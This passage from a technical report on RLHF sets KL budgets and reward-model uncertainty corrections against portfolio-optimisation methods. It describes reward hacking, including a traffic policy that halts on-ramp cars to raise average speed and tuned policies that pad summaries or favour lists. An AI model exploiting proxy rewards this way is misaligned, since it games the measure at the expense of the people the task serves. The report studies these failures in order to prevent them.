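An error in c matters more than an equal error in reliability. Since the best KL is ρ²s²/(2c²), halving the reliability halves the budget, while halving c quadruples it. Developers who estimate c at half its true value lose the whole net gain. But they can also reduce c. If averaging the weights of the models before and after tuning preserves old abilities, as the earlier experiments on forgetting suggest, it lowers c and justifies a larger budget.

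### A guarantee that needs only the correlation

A reward model's errors are rarely independent noise. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes only that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation over the reference policy's behaviour, and allows them to differ by any amount elsewhere. It defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy gets.

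One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of other vehicles. The true reward is a short commute, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy optimised for average speed stops cars on the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway speeds up while the drivers on the ramps never arrive.

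Their theorem sets a minimum for the true gain. In the notation used here, with their correlation r written as ρ, it is

true gain / s ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain / σ − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

The χ² divergence is the variance of a, the relative change in each response's probability. Its square root equals t for small moves but grows much faster than t for larger ones. When rewards are normally distributed, a tilted policy 2 nats from its reference has a t of 2 and a √χ² of 7.3.

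Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a tighter minimum. With g for the proxy gain divided by σ, it is

true gain / s ≥ ρg − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²)

This rearrangement, original to this report, makes the two results easier to use. Let κ = g/√χ², the correlation between a and the proxy reward. Both minimums are then positive exactly when ρ² + κ² > 1. This follows because correlations are cosines of angles. If the angle between the true reward and the proxy and the angle between the proxy and the policy's changes add up to less than 90 degrees, the changes must point at least partly towards the true reward.

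For a tilted policy with normally distributed rewards, κ starts at 1 and falls with distance from the reference. With a reliability of 0.5, some improvement is therefore guaranteed up to 0.63 nats, and the guaranteed gain is largest at 0.19 nats. With a reliability of 0.9, some improvement is guaranteed up to 1.8 nats. True reward may well keep rising past these points, because the guarantee covers the worst case, in which the proxy's errors fall on exactly the outputs the policy is moving toward.

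Laidlaw and colleagues tested KL and χ² penalties in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for three of these settings, using the best penalty weight for each method. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Blood glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
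| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | Same as on actions |

In the chatbot setting, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Either penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. χ² beat KL by 0.13 points, but the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so this is weak evidence for switching to χ². The experiment also used the true reward to choose the penalty weights, which a developer usually can't do.

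In the glucose experiment, the policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of the drug. Penalising changes in the glucose levels that the policy reached helped, but penalising changes in each dose didn't, because small changes add up and take the patient's glucose far from its healthy range. A language model that takes many steps with tools could drift in the same way if its budget limits only the average KL per action.

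Liu and colleagues ran their method in the same five settings and got better worst-case rewards, which the method maximises, and similar true rewards. They note that there is no principled way to choose the correlation. They trained policies at several assumed correlations and kept the value that gave the best worst-case result. For the chatbot, that correlation was 0.4.

Developers with access to a better judge can measure the correlation instead. With 400 independently sampled responses and a true correlation of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.03. They should compare responses to the same prompt, because some prompts get higher scores whatever the response, and pooling responses across prompts can distort the correlation. Fund managers have no such shortcut, and one with an information ratio of 0.2 a year needs about 100 years of returns before the average gain reaches two standard errors.

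### A correlation that falls as the policy moves

A proxy reward that correlates with the true reward over the reference policy's responses may not do so over the tuned policy's. In all five settings that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, the correlation broke down under optimisation.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) shows that the gap between expected proxy and true reward is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data times √(1 + χ²). For a tilted policy with normally distributed rewards, an original calculation simplifies this multiplier to exp(KL). It is 2.7 at 1 nat and 55 at 4 nats, so the limit soon becomes too loose to be useful.

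But Tang and colleagues measure χ² from the data that trained the reward model, not from the reference policy. If the comparisons came from an older model or covered different kinds of prompts, the reward model may already be unreliable at zero KL.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the spread of rewards also depends on the policy. A reward model can separate one policy's responses clearly and give nearly equal scores to another's. When the spread is small, policy gradient training is slow even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. In the paper's experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy sometimes worked better than training on the true reward because the proxy's scores were more spread out. Developers who change the reference policy should therefore measure ρ and σ again.

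A simple model shows how a falling correlation affects the budget. Suppose that the true gain from each further step declines steadily from ρs at the reference to zero at distance t₀. True reward is then a quadratic in √KL, which is the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. With a cost of c per nat, the best distance satisfies

1/t = c/(ρs) + 1/t₀

In the example with a reliability of one half, the best budget was 1 nat. It drops to 0.46 nats if the gain from further steps runs out at t₀ = 3, or 4.5 nats. Because the gain runs out, there is a best distance even when c is zero, and it is t₀.

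The rule for β can also do without the assumption of normal rewards. An original calculation shows that, for the tilted policy, the net gain stops rising when

β = c / b

where b is the slope from regressing true reward on proxy reward over the tuned policy's own responses. With independent Gaussian noise, b is ρ² at every distance, which gives the earlier rule. If b falls as the policy moves, β has to be higher. Developers can check this after a run by labelling a sample of the tuned policy's responses. If b times β is below c, the policy has probably gone too far.

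When c is zero, the policy should stop where b reaches zero, because a higher score there no longer means a better answer on average. In the bread example, this happens at a β of 2.18 and a KL of 0.07 nats, where the vague answer and the wrong one are equally likely.

### Finding the peak with a better judge

The most direct way to set a budget is to measure true reward at several distances from the reference and choose the distance where it is highest. The measurements might come from a panel of experts, or from a reward model that needs too much compute to use throughout training.

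HedgeTune, the procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, does this for best-of-n and related sampling methods without running them at every setting. It needs a set of responses from the reference policy, each with a proxy score and a true score. It first converts the proxy scores to ranks u between 0 and 1. Reweighting the same responses by the earlier factor for best-of-n, n · uⁿ⁻¹, gives the expected true reward for any n. HedgeTune then looks for the n at which a small increase no longer changes that expectation:

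∫ r*(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

Here r*(u) is the average true reward at rank u. For the softer rule that sometimes picks lower-scoring responses, the stopping point is where true reward and proxy rank have zero covariance among the responses it selects. This is the same stopping point as in the bread example, with ranks in place of scores.

True reward can have more than one peak, so computing the whole curve and picking its highest point is safer than accepting the first solution. If distance from the reference is itself harmful, the developers should subtract c times the KL from the curve before picking the point.

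The amount of data needed grows quickly with n because reweighting depends mostly on the few responses with the highest proxy scores. By a standard formula, 1,000 labelled responses are equivalent to about 120 direct samples for best-of-16 and about 30 for best-of-64. Khalaf and colleagues' experiment used about 10 million responses with true scores, far more than people could label. Since proxy scores are easy to produce, developers can score a much larger set, send the judge mainly high-scoring responses, and adjust the weights to correct for that selection.

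Reinforcement learning doesn't produce exactly the policy that the formulas describe, so the developers have to save the model at several points in training and label new responses from each. Locating the peak precisely takes many labels. Suppose the gain at the peak is one standard deviation of true reward and the curve is quadratic in √KL. A policy at 80% of the peak's √KL then gains 4% less, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations. Detecting this difference at two standard errors would take about 5,000 labelled responses from each policy.

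Because the peak is flat, the best budget is hard to find, but missing it slightly does little harm. Larger errors do more harm when the budget is too high than when it is too low, as the earlier curves showed, so if several saved models look equally good, the developers should choose the one closest to the reference. They should then label a fresh sample of its outputs, because the highest of several noisy averages usually overstates the model's true quality.

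Judge errors that are unrelated to the proxy reward average out and leave the peak where it was. But if the judge shares a weakness with the reward model, such as a preference for long answers, the measured curve keeps rising after true reward has begun to fall, and the budget is set too large. A judge from a different model family, or one that checks facts instead of rating style, is less likely to share the reward model's errors.

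It is also unclear how well a budget transfers from one model to another. Gao and colleagues found that true reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies of different sizes. Çağatan and Akgün, however, found that their largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, trained stably with a KL penalty and used little KL, and they concluded that workable budgets vary with model size. They did not search for the peak, so their result doesn't overturn the earlier one. A developer who takes a budget from a smaller model should test it on a few hundred labelled responses before relying on it.

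## Correcting the reward estimate before optimising it

The budget rules in the previous section apply the same reliability figure to every response. But a reward model scores some responses much more accurately than others, and optimisation favours the ones whose scores are too high. Developers can address this before optimising by lowering the scores they have least reason to trust. Fund managers have made similar corrections to return forecasts since the early 1990s.

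### Black and Litterman's starting point

A manager with an opinion about two stocks still has to give the optimiser a forecast for every stock in the index. In 1992 Fischer Black and Robert Litterman proposed starting from the returns that would make the benchmark the best portfolio to hold. If w is the vector of benchmark weights and γ is now the investor's aversion to total variance, these implied returns are

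Π = γΣw

The manager then adds views. Each view is a forecast for a combination of stocks, such as one stock's return minus another's, and has its own standard error. Michaud, Esch and Michaud (2012), in *Deconstructing Black-Litterman*, write the revised forecasts as

Π + ΣPᵀ(Ω/τ + PΣPᵀ)⁻¹(Q − PΠ)

P lists the combinations, and Q lists the manager's forecasts for them. Ω is the covariance of the errors in the views, and τΣ is the covariance of the errors in the implied returns. The last bracket is the gap between the views and the implied returns, and the terms before it determine how much of that gap to accept for each stock.

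Suppose an index holds 60% in stock A and 40% in stock B. Each has a volatility of 20% a year, and their correlation is 0.5. With γ at 2.5, the implied returns are 8% for A and 7% for B, but the manager expects B to beat A by 3 percentage points. With τ at 0.04, the implied gap between the two returns has a standard error of 4 points.

| Standard error of the view | Weight on the view | Forecasts for A and B | Holdings in A and B |
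|---|---|---|---|
| No view | 0% | 8.0%, 7.0% | 60%, 40% |
| 8 points | 20% | 7.6%, 7.4% | 52%, 48% |
| 4 points | 50% | 7.0%, 8.0% | 40%, 60% |
| 0 points | 100% | 6.0%, 9.0% | 20%, 80% |

A manager with no views holds the benchmark, and a manager with vague views stays close to it.

Michaud and his co-authors object that the method treats Σ as known exactly and the benchmark as the best portfolio. They add that users adjust τ until the short positions disappear, which amounts to changing one's beliefs to get an acceptable answer. In their example, a manager expects US shares to beat European shares by 5 points, with a standard error of 5. The implied gap is −1.5 points, with a standard deviation of 16.7. The revised forecast is 4.5 points, and the fund sells French and German shares short.

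But 16.7 points is the volatility of a single year's return, which greatly overstates the uncertainty about the average return. This report's own calculation uses τ = 1/18, to match the 18 years of data behind the estimates. The forecast then falls to 1.0 points, and the fund keeps small positive holdings in both countries. The short positions in this example therefore come mainly from the choice of τ.

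### Averaging over resampled histories

Michaud's own method, which he and Robert Michaud patented, corrects the portfolio instead of the forecasts. The manager simulates many return histories consistent with the data, optimises a portfolio for each, and averages the weights.

Without limits on the fund's holdings, averaging makes little difference, because weights that are too high in some simulations cancel weights that are too low in others. A ban on short selling prevents some of this cancelling. Suppose an optimiser without limits would hold −5% of the fund in a stock, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. An ordinary long-only optimiser holds none of it. Resampling holds 2%, because some simulations produce a positive holding and none can produce a negative one. If the standard error is 20 points, the holding rises to 5.7%. These original calculations cover only one stock on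 its own, but they show a drawback of resampling, which can buy more of a stock because its forecast is less certain.

In *Resampling vs. Shrinkage for Benchmarked Managers*, Wolf tested a variant of Michaud's method that resamples only the covariance matrix Σ, not the expected returns. He used the 30 largest US stocks from 1983 to 2002, with simulated forecasts and no short selling. When managers aimed to beat the benchmark by 3 percentage points a year, the information ratio was 0.97 with no correction, 1.01 with resampling and 1.24 with covariance shrinkage, which pulls extreme estimates in Σ towards typical values. At a target of 6 points, resampling did slightly worse than no correction. Because Wolf tested only this variant and helped to invent the shrinkage method, the results are weak evidence against Michaud's full method, but they give little reason to prefer it.

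### The reference policy as a prior

The formula for the tilted reference, π₀ · exp(r/β) / Z, has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and the tuned policy as the posterior. If the reward model gives every response the same score, the policy stays at the reference, as a manager without views holds the benchmark.

The parallel does not extend to confidence, because Black and Litterman attach a separate standard error to each view, while β applies equally to every score. To follow them more closely, developers would first multiply each score's distance from the average by that score's reliability, s²/(s² + σ²). This replaces the earlier uniform shrinkage with a separate factor for each response. Here s² is the variance of true quality across responses, and σ², for the rest of this section, is the error variance of one response's score.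 With s = 1, a score 2 points above average shrinks to 1.6 points above if its error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and to 1.0 if the standard deviation is 1.

### Ensembles of reward models

To use such a correction, developers need an estimate of σ² for each response. The usual approach is to train several reward models and see how much they disagree. For example, five models might all give response X a score of 2, while four of them give response Y a 4 and the fifth gives it −1. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the models' scores.

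| Rule | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 3 |
| Minimum | 2 | −1 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2 | 1 |

The mean favours Y, and the two cautious rules favour X. The cautious rules need the models' scores to be comparable. Since comparisons determine only the differences between scores, each model could add its own constant to all its scores for a given prompt, and the models would then seem to disagree when they don't. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) handled this with a small training penalty that keeps each pair's total score near zero.

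Coste and colleagues repeated the 2022 over-optimisation experiment with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and reversing a quarter of the labels in some runs. Their ensembles had five members, trained on the same data with different random seeds. Under best-of-n with proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final true reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The cautious rules for combining the members' scores showed no over-optimisation up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, but taking the mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

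Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with real human comparisons. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed much more on the responses of tuned policies, especially between models from different pretraining runs. In best-of-n summarisation with their largest models, the summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the untuned policy's 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble from five separate runs. The minimum rule was generally worse than the other ways of combining scores.

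None of these ensembles could detect an error that all its members made. After tuning against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of those in the helpfulness data. Summaries tuned for quality doubled in length, and summaries tuned for factual accuracy left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that when responses are far from the training data, all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so they disagree little even though the error is large.

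Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) have since proved a matching result in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. As developers average more independently trained reward models, the tuned policy's true reward approaches what it would be if the policy were tuned on the models' long-run average score. The gap shrinks like one over the square root of the number of models. If that long-run average is biased, adding models doesn't remove the bias.

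Ensembles also take more memory and computing time. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, reduced both by giving a single model several small sets of extra weights. These sets tended to be too similar, so the researchers added a training term that makes them differ more.

### A penalty derived from the KL objective

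The three rules began as rules of thumb. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one formula. They give each response a probability distribution p over possible rewards instead of a single score. An imagined adversary can replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays for the change in KL divergence. The response's effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

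min over Q of  E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

This is the developers' own problem with the sign of the reward reversed, so the solution is again a tilted distribution, with Q proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β). Its KL divergence from p is −E_Q[r]/β − ln E[exp(−r/β)], where the second average is over p. Putting this into the objective cancels E_Q[r] and leaves

effective reward = −β ln E[exp(−r/β)]

If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the average inside the logarithm is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the effective reward becomes

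μ − σ²/(2β)

That is the third ensemble rule, with the variance multiplied by 1/(2β). The exact formula approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β falls to zero. The table applies both forms to response Y, whose scores have a mean of 3 and a variance of 4.

| β | Exact formula | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −5.00 |

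At β = 0.25, the normal form gives a reward far below any of the five scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles because five models are too few to estimate the finer shape of p, and even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%.

They also show that the Bayesian reading alone doesn't imply caution. Averaging the likelihood exp(r/β) over the uncertain reward is equivalent to using the reward μ + σ²/(2β), which raises the rewards of uncertain responses. Tuning a separate policy on each reward model and averaging the policies has roughly the same effect if their normalising constants Z are similar. This policy averaging is the closest counterpart to Michaud's resampling and has the same drawback.

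Hahami and colleagues ran no training experiments, but the earlier example of careful answers and guesses can be used to test the correction. In that example, the reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 on careful answers and 1 on guesses. The corrected figures below are this report's own calculations, which subtract σ²/(2β) from each score.

| β | KL, raw scores | True reward, raw scores | KL, corrected scores | True reward, corrected scores |
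|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.375 | 1.69 | 0.70 | 1.22 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 7.01 | 0.24 | 2.36 | 0.99 |

With the correction, true reward keeps rising as β falls. Noise multiplies the total weight of each kind of answer by exp(σ²/(2β²)) on average, and subtracting σ²/(2β) from the scores cancels this factor exactly.

Hahami and colleagues use one β both to hold the policy near its reference and to set the penalty for uncertainty. They do this for simplicity and say that the two values need not be equal. Equal values are exactly right when errors are independent and normal and training reaches the tilted policy.

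Real runs often stop well before that point, and the formula then subtracts too much. Coste and colleagues used a β of 0.01 in their main reinforcement-learning runs, for which the formula would subtract 50 times the variance, but the best multiple in their best-of-n experiments was 0.5. Zhai and colleagues avoid the problem by setting separate coefficients for KL and for the ensemble's standard deviation. Developers who want one formula should use the β that corresponds to how far the policy will actually move from its reference.

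Subtracting variance isn't always right, either. If μ is already the best estimate of true reward, a developer who cares only about average true reward should use μ unchanged. Raw scores aren't best estimates, because the highest ones tend to be inflated. Both the penalty and Black–Litterman shrinkage correct for that, but they treat low scores differently. If β, s and σ are all 1, shrinkage raises a score from 2 points below average to 1 point below, while the penalty lowers it to 2.5 points below. The penalty therefore suits developers who want to avoid unfamiliar responses even when they might be good.

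### Guarding against regret instead of low reward

Cautious rules can discard useful information. Standard distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) considers changes to the proxy rewards for a prompt that total at most δ points, and chooses the policy with the highest reward under the worst such change. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes DRRO, which considers the same changes but minimises worst-case regret, the gap in reward between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same changed rewards.

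Write rᵢ and πᵢ for the proxy reward and probability of response i. The worst-case regret has an exact form:

δ + maxᵢ(rᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σᵢ πᵢrᵢ

The adversary puts the whole change on one response, raising the reward of a response that scores well but has a low probability. The best defence is to give some probability to the closest competitors of the top response. In the bread example, where the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, a δ of 2 gives the top response 75% and the second response 25%, whereas DRO gives them 50% each.

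The paper proves that DRRO's true reward is at least as high as DRO's if the proxy ranks every response correctly. This condition matters in the bread example, where the proxy ranks a wrong answer first and a useful one second, so expected true reward is 0.25 under DRRO and 0.50 under DRO.

In training, DRRO adds a bonus to responses with high scores and low probabilities. It works within GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several sampled responses to each prompt. The paper treats KL penalties as a last resort, and the objective has none. But the algorithm still measures KL from the starting model and increases δ as the policy moves away.

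The experiments trained a policy with 500 million parameters, and a separate, larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives the highest average true reward over five runs, measured as the improvement over the starting model.

| Method | Peak true reward | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
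| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 33 |
| Ensemble mean minus disagreement | 1.00 | 36 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 33 |
| DRRO | 1.43 | 32 |

DRRO's lead over GRPO is about 13%. The researchers tuned its settings with a stronger reward model and report each method at its best point, so a developer without such a model should expect a smaller lead. Both ensemble methods did worse than plain GRPO, contrary to the results of Coste and colleagues. Ensembles may therefore help less when the single reward model is already fairly accurate.

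### Weighting samples by their uncertainty

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, estimate uncertainty with one reward model. It predicts a range for each response's reward, and the researchers adjust the ranges on held-out data until they contain the true label about 90% of the time. This technique is called conformal prediction. They turn the width of each range into an error variance and multiply the response's influence on training by

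signal variance / (signal variance + error variance)

This is the Black–Litterman weight for a single view. The weighting matters for GRPO because one inflated score can distort a whole group. In the paper's example, four responses have an average score of 9. Training discourages a useful response that scores 8, because it falls below the average, and strongly encourages a padded response that scores 20. If the padded response has a wide range, the weighting removes most of that encouragement.

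Their conversion from width to variance appears to be wrong. It divides the full width of the range by the normal multiplier (1.645 for a 90% range), when it should divide the half-width. For normal errors, this makes the error variance four times too large. With a signal variance of 1 and a true error variance of 0.25, a response gets a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.8.

According to the paper's abstract, the method reduces reward hacking, but the reported experiments test only the reward model. On HelpSteer, a set of rated answers, predictions for the least uncertain half of the responses had an R² of 0.543, compared with 0.527 for the best rival method and 0.357 for a random half. The researchers list tests on policies as future work and acknowledge that the ranges may become unreliable as the policy moves away from the data used to adjust them, which is when developers would need them most.

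### Does a corrected reward replace the limit?

In the example with careful answers and guesses, the correction made a limit unnecessary, but only because the error variances were known. Suppose an ensemble's members share most of their mistakes about guesses, so that the standard deviation estimated from their scores is 0.5 for both kinds of answer. The correction then subtracts the same amount from every score and leaves the policy unchanged, so at β = 0.25 the true reward is 0.24 again.

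The experiments also support keeping a limit. Coste and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies against cautious ensembles of reward models. Without a KL penalty, these policies still over-optimised, though less than policies trained against a single reward model. A β of 0.01 stopped this with almost no loss of true reward, while a single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which lowered the final true reward considerably. The correction therefore allowed a penalty 20 times smaller, but some penalty was still needed. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models from separate pretraining runs. A judge trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles rarely detected over-optimisation, but a judge that had not seen those comparisons detected more.

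DRRO comes closest to doing without a limit, but its true reward also falls after the peak, so developers still have to decide when to stop. Its exact solution also leaves out the reference policy, which is the sensible policy to return to when developers distrust the reward completely. Instead, as δ grows, the solution approaches equal probability for every possible response, and for a language model most possible responses are gibberish. The training method avoids this in practice because it only compares responses that the current policy produces.

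Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a theoretical reason to combine the two measures. For a reward error of a given size, their upper bound on the lost true reward grows exponentially as β falls. The actual loss may be much smaller, but if a correction leaves some error, the guarantee is much weaker when the policy can move far from its reference.

Correcting the reward also doesn't address the other drawbacks of straying far from the reference. In the two-stock example, a manager who gives the view half the weight moves 20% of the fund from A to B. That produces a tracking error of 4% a year, more than three times Norway's limit, even if the revised forecasts are the best available. For a language model, the comparable drawback is losing abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

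A successful correction is still a good reason to raise the budget, because it makes the proxy more reliable. Developers should measure the improvement with a judge that shares neither the ensemble's pretraining nor its comparisons.

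## Spending less of the budget where the reward is uncertain

Developers who distrust some of a reward model's scores can also change the limit instead of the scores. Moving towards a response with an uncertain score then uses more of the budget than moving equally far towards one with a reliable score. Fund managers call this robust portfolio optimisation.

### Planning for the worst plausible forecasts

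If Ω is the covariance matrix of the errors in a manager's alphas, the true alphas probably lie within an ellipsoid centred on the estimates. The ellipsoid is long in directions where the forecasts are poor and short where they are good. Donald Goldfarb and Garud Iyengar helped to bring robust optimisation to portfolio choice in 2003. The method picks the portfolio that does best under the worst alphas in the ellipsoid. Cornuéjols, Elçi and Patil, in *Addressing Estimation Errors on Expected Asset Returns through Robust Portfolio Optimization*, give the standard form, which for active weights x is to

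maximise  α · x − k√(xᵀΩx)

The square root is the standard error of the expected gain α · x, and k sets the size of the ellipsoid. The worst case is therefore k standard errors below the estimate.

This standard error has the same form as tracking error, √(xᵀΣx), but it measures uncertainty about the forecasts rather than variation in returns. More data shrinks Ω but doesn't change Σ. A stock's volatility doesn't determine how reliable its alpha forecast is.

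In the three-stock example, moving 5% of the fund from the first stock to the third had an expected gain of 0.2 percentage points and a tracking error of 1%. Suppose the manager had estimated the alphas by averaging 16 years of returns, so that Ω = Σ/16. The gain then has a standard error of 0.25 points. With k = 1, the worst case is a loss of 0.05 points, so the manager should hold the index. With 100 years of returns, the standard error is 0.1 points and the best tracking error is 0.5%, half of what the manager would choose by trusting the alphas.

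The manager makes the same trade in both cases and changes only its size, because Ω is proportional to Σ. *Portfolio optimization in the presence of estimation errors* (Cornuéjols, Elçi and Köppe, 2022) shows that if Ω is proportional to Σ and the fund uses all of its risk limit, the extra term is a constant, so the robust portfolio is the same as the ordinary one.

This report's own calculation gives the counterpart for language models. Suppose developers draw n responses from the reference policy, have people rate them, and average the ratings of each distinct response. Response y receives about n · π₀(y) ratings, so the error variance of its average is proportional to 1/π₀(y). For small changes in the policy, KL is approximately proportional to the sum of squared changes in probability, each weighted by the same factor, 1/π₀(y). An ordinary KL limit therefore already accounts for uncertainty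 in the right proportions when the only source of error is that rare responses have fewer ratings. This need not hold for a reward model, which generalises from one response to another and may score a common response inaccurately and a rare one accurately.

Evidence from finance that robust optimisation helps is modest. Cornuéjols, Elçi and Patil tested it on simulated returns. On data modelled on 11 stock-market sectors, knowing the true expected returns would have raised a portfolio's return from about 1.3% to 2% a month at one level of risk. Across all their datasets, the best robust portfolios closed 6% of the gap between ordinary portfolios and those built with the true expected returns, and 8% when expected returns drifted over time.

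Even that gain probably has little to do with estimation error. The paper used diagonal matrices for Ω, which ignore correlations between errors. On monthly data, penalising volatile assets most usually did worse than no penalty, although it is the natural choice because their average returns are the hardest to estimate. Penalising stable assets most did better, partly because those portfolios took more risk. The ranking reversed on Sharpe ratio. The paper also set the strength of the penalty by searching for the value that gave the best results, which a manager can't do.

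Another objection is that robust optimisation assumes every error will hurt the portfolio. Ceria and Stubbs (2006), in *Incorporating estimation errors into portfolio selection*, assume instead that as many errors help it as hurt it. Their portfolios typically beat ordinary ones in simulations.

### The limit with the lowest chance of harm

Banerjee and colleagues apply an uncertainty-weighted limit to language models. They define the risk of an update as the probability that the tuned policy's expected true reward is no higher than the reference policy's. In their first example, the reference policy chooses equally often among three responses. The worst response has the most uncertain score, so it often scores highest. Over 1,000 simulated reward models, a policy that ignored the uncertainty had a 39% chance of ending up no better than the reference, compared with 0.15% for a policy that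 took it into account. The second figure is imprecise because it amounts to only one or two simulations in 1,000.

The theorem covers small updates. Let d be the vector of changes in the responses' probabilities, and suppose the budget limits dᵀHd for some matrix H. For a Euclidean limit, H is the identity matrix. For a KL limit, H is approximately the diagonal matrix with entries 1/π₀(y). If the proxy rewards R equal the true rewards r* plus normal errors with covariance Ω, the best update is proportional to H⁻¹(R − c1), where the constant c makes the changes sum to zero.

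Now let v be the direction the policy would take if the proxy rewards were exactly right. Because H is symmetric, the true gain from the actual update has the same sign as R · v, which is normally distributed with mean r* · v and variance vᵀΩv. The risk is therefore

Φ(−z),  where z = (r* · v) / √(vᵀΩv)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The risk is lowest when H = Ω.

The ratio z is an information ratio with Ω in place of Σ. Roll's manager, who seeks the least tracking error for a given gain, holds active weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ − m1). Similarly, the safest policy moves in proportion to Ω⁻¹(r* − c1), where c has the same formula as m. This comparison is original to this report. It makes the theorem less surprising, because a fund's chance of trailing its index in a given year is also Φ of minus its information ratio.

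When errors on different responses are independent, Ω is diagonal, and the direction of the update comes from a score for each response:

S(y) = (R(y) − c) / σ²(y)

Here σ²(y) is the error variance, and c is the average proxy reward with each response weighted by 1/σ²(y). The next table shows an original example in which the reference policy gives three responses equally often. Their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy rewards scatter around these values.

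| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Error variance | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average direction, ordinary limit | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average direction, limit weighted by Ω | 0.36 | 1.82 | −2.18 |

On average, the ordinary update moves probability from C to A. The weighted update moves most of it to B, whose advantage over C is smaller but much better established. The risk falls from 17% to 6%.

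The weighted update is safer, but it gains about 20% less true reward on average if the developers set β so that both updates use the same KL on average. The theorem doesn't account for this loss because risk measures only how often an update fails, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. The size of a small update doesn't affect its risk either, so the theorem doesn't help developers choose how large the budget should be.

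### Two responses, several answers

A smaller example shows how differently the proposals treat uncertainty. Suppose β = 1 and a reference policy gives two responses equally often. The first has a proxy reward of 2 and an error variance of 4, and the second has a proxy reward of 1 and an error variance of 0.25. The middle column gives the probability each rule assigns to the first response, and the last column gives that probability if both responses have a proxy reward of 1. All the figures are original calculations.

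| Rule | Proxies 2 and 1 | Proxies 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tilt | 73% | 50% |
| Variance discount, μ − σ²/(2β) | 29% | 13% |
| Variance-weighted KL | 26% | 20% |
| Tilt by the score S | 62% | 50% |

The third rule comes from the 2025 version of the work, in which Banerjee and colleagues multiply each response's log-ratio by its error variance before averaging. The penalty is β · E[σ²(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))]. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

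π(y) = π₀(y) · exp((R(y) − b) / (βσ²(y)) − 1)

The baseline b has to make the probabilities add up to one. In the example, b is 0.65, which gives the first response 26%.

The 2025 version instead states the solution as π₀(y) · exp(R(y) / (βσ²(y))), rescaled to add up to one, which leaves out the baseline b. Rescaling can't replace it, because b is divided by a different variance for each response. This formula gives the first response a probability of only 3%. Subtracting 2 from both proxy rewards should change nothing, but it raises that probability to 98%.

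Even with the correct solution, the uncertain response falls to 20% when the two responses score the same, although the policy then has no reason to leave the reference. The weighted average of log-ratios isn't a true distance, because a small move away from uncertain responses makes it negative. It therefore applies an implicit discount of about βσ² to each response's reward, which causes most of the fall from 73% to 26%.

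The quadratic limit in the 2026 version has no such discount. It reduces how far the policy moves towards the uncertain response, but when there are only two responses it never reverses the direction, because probability can only move from one to the other. Developers need a discount if they want the policy to avoid uncertain responses, and the weighted limit if they want it to rely on the best-supported differences between responses.

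### From the theorem to a training method

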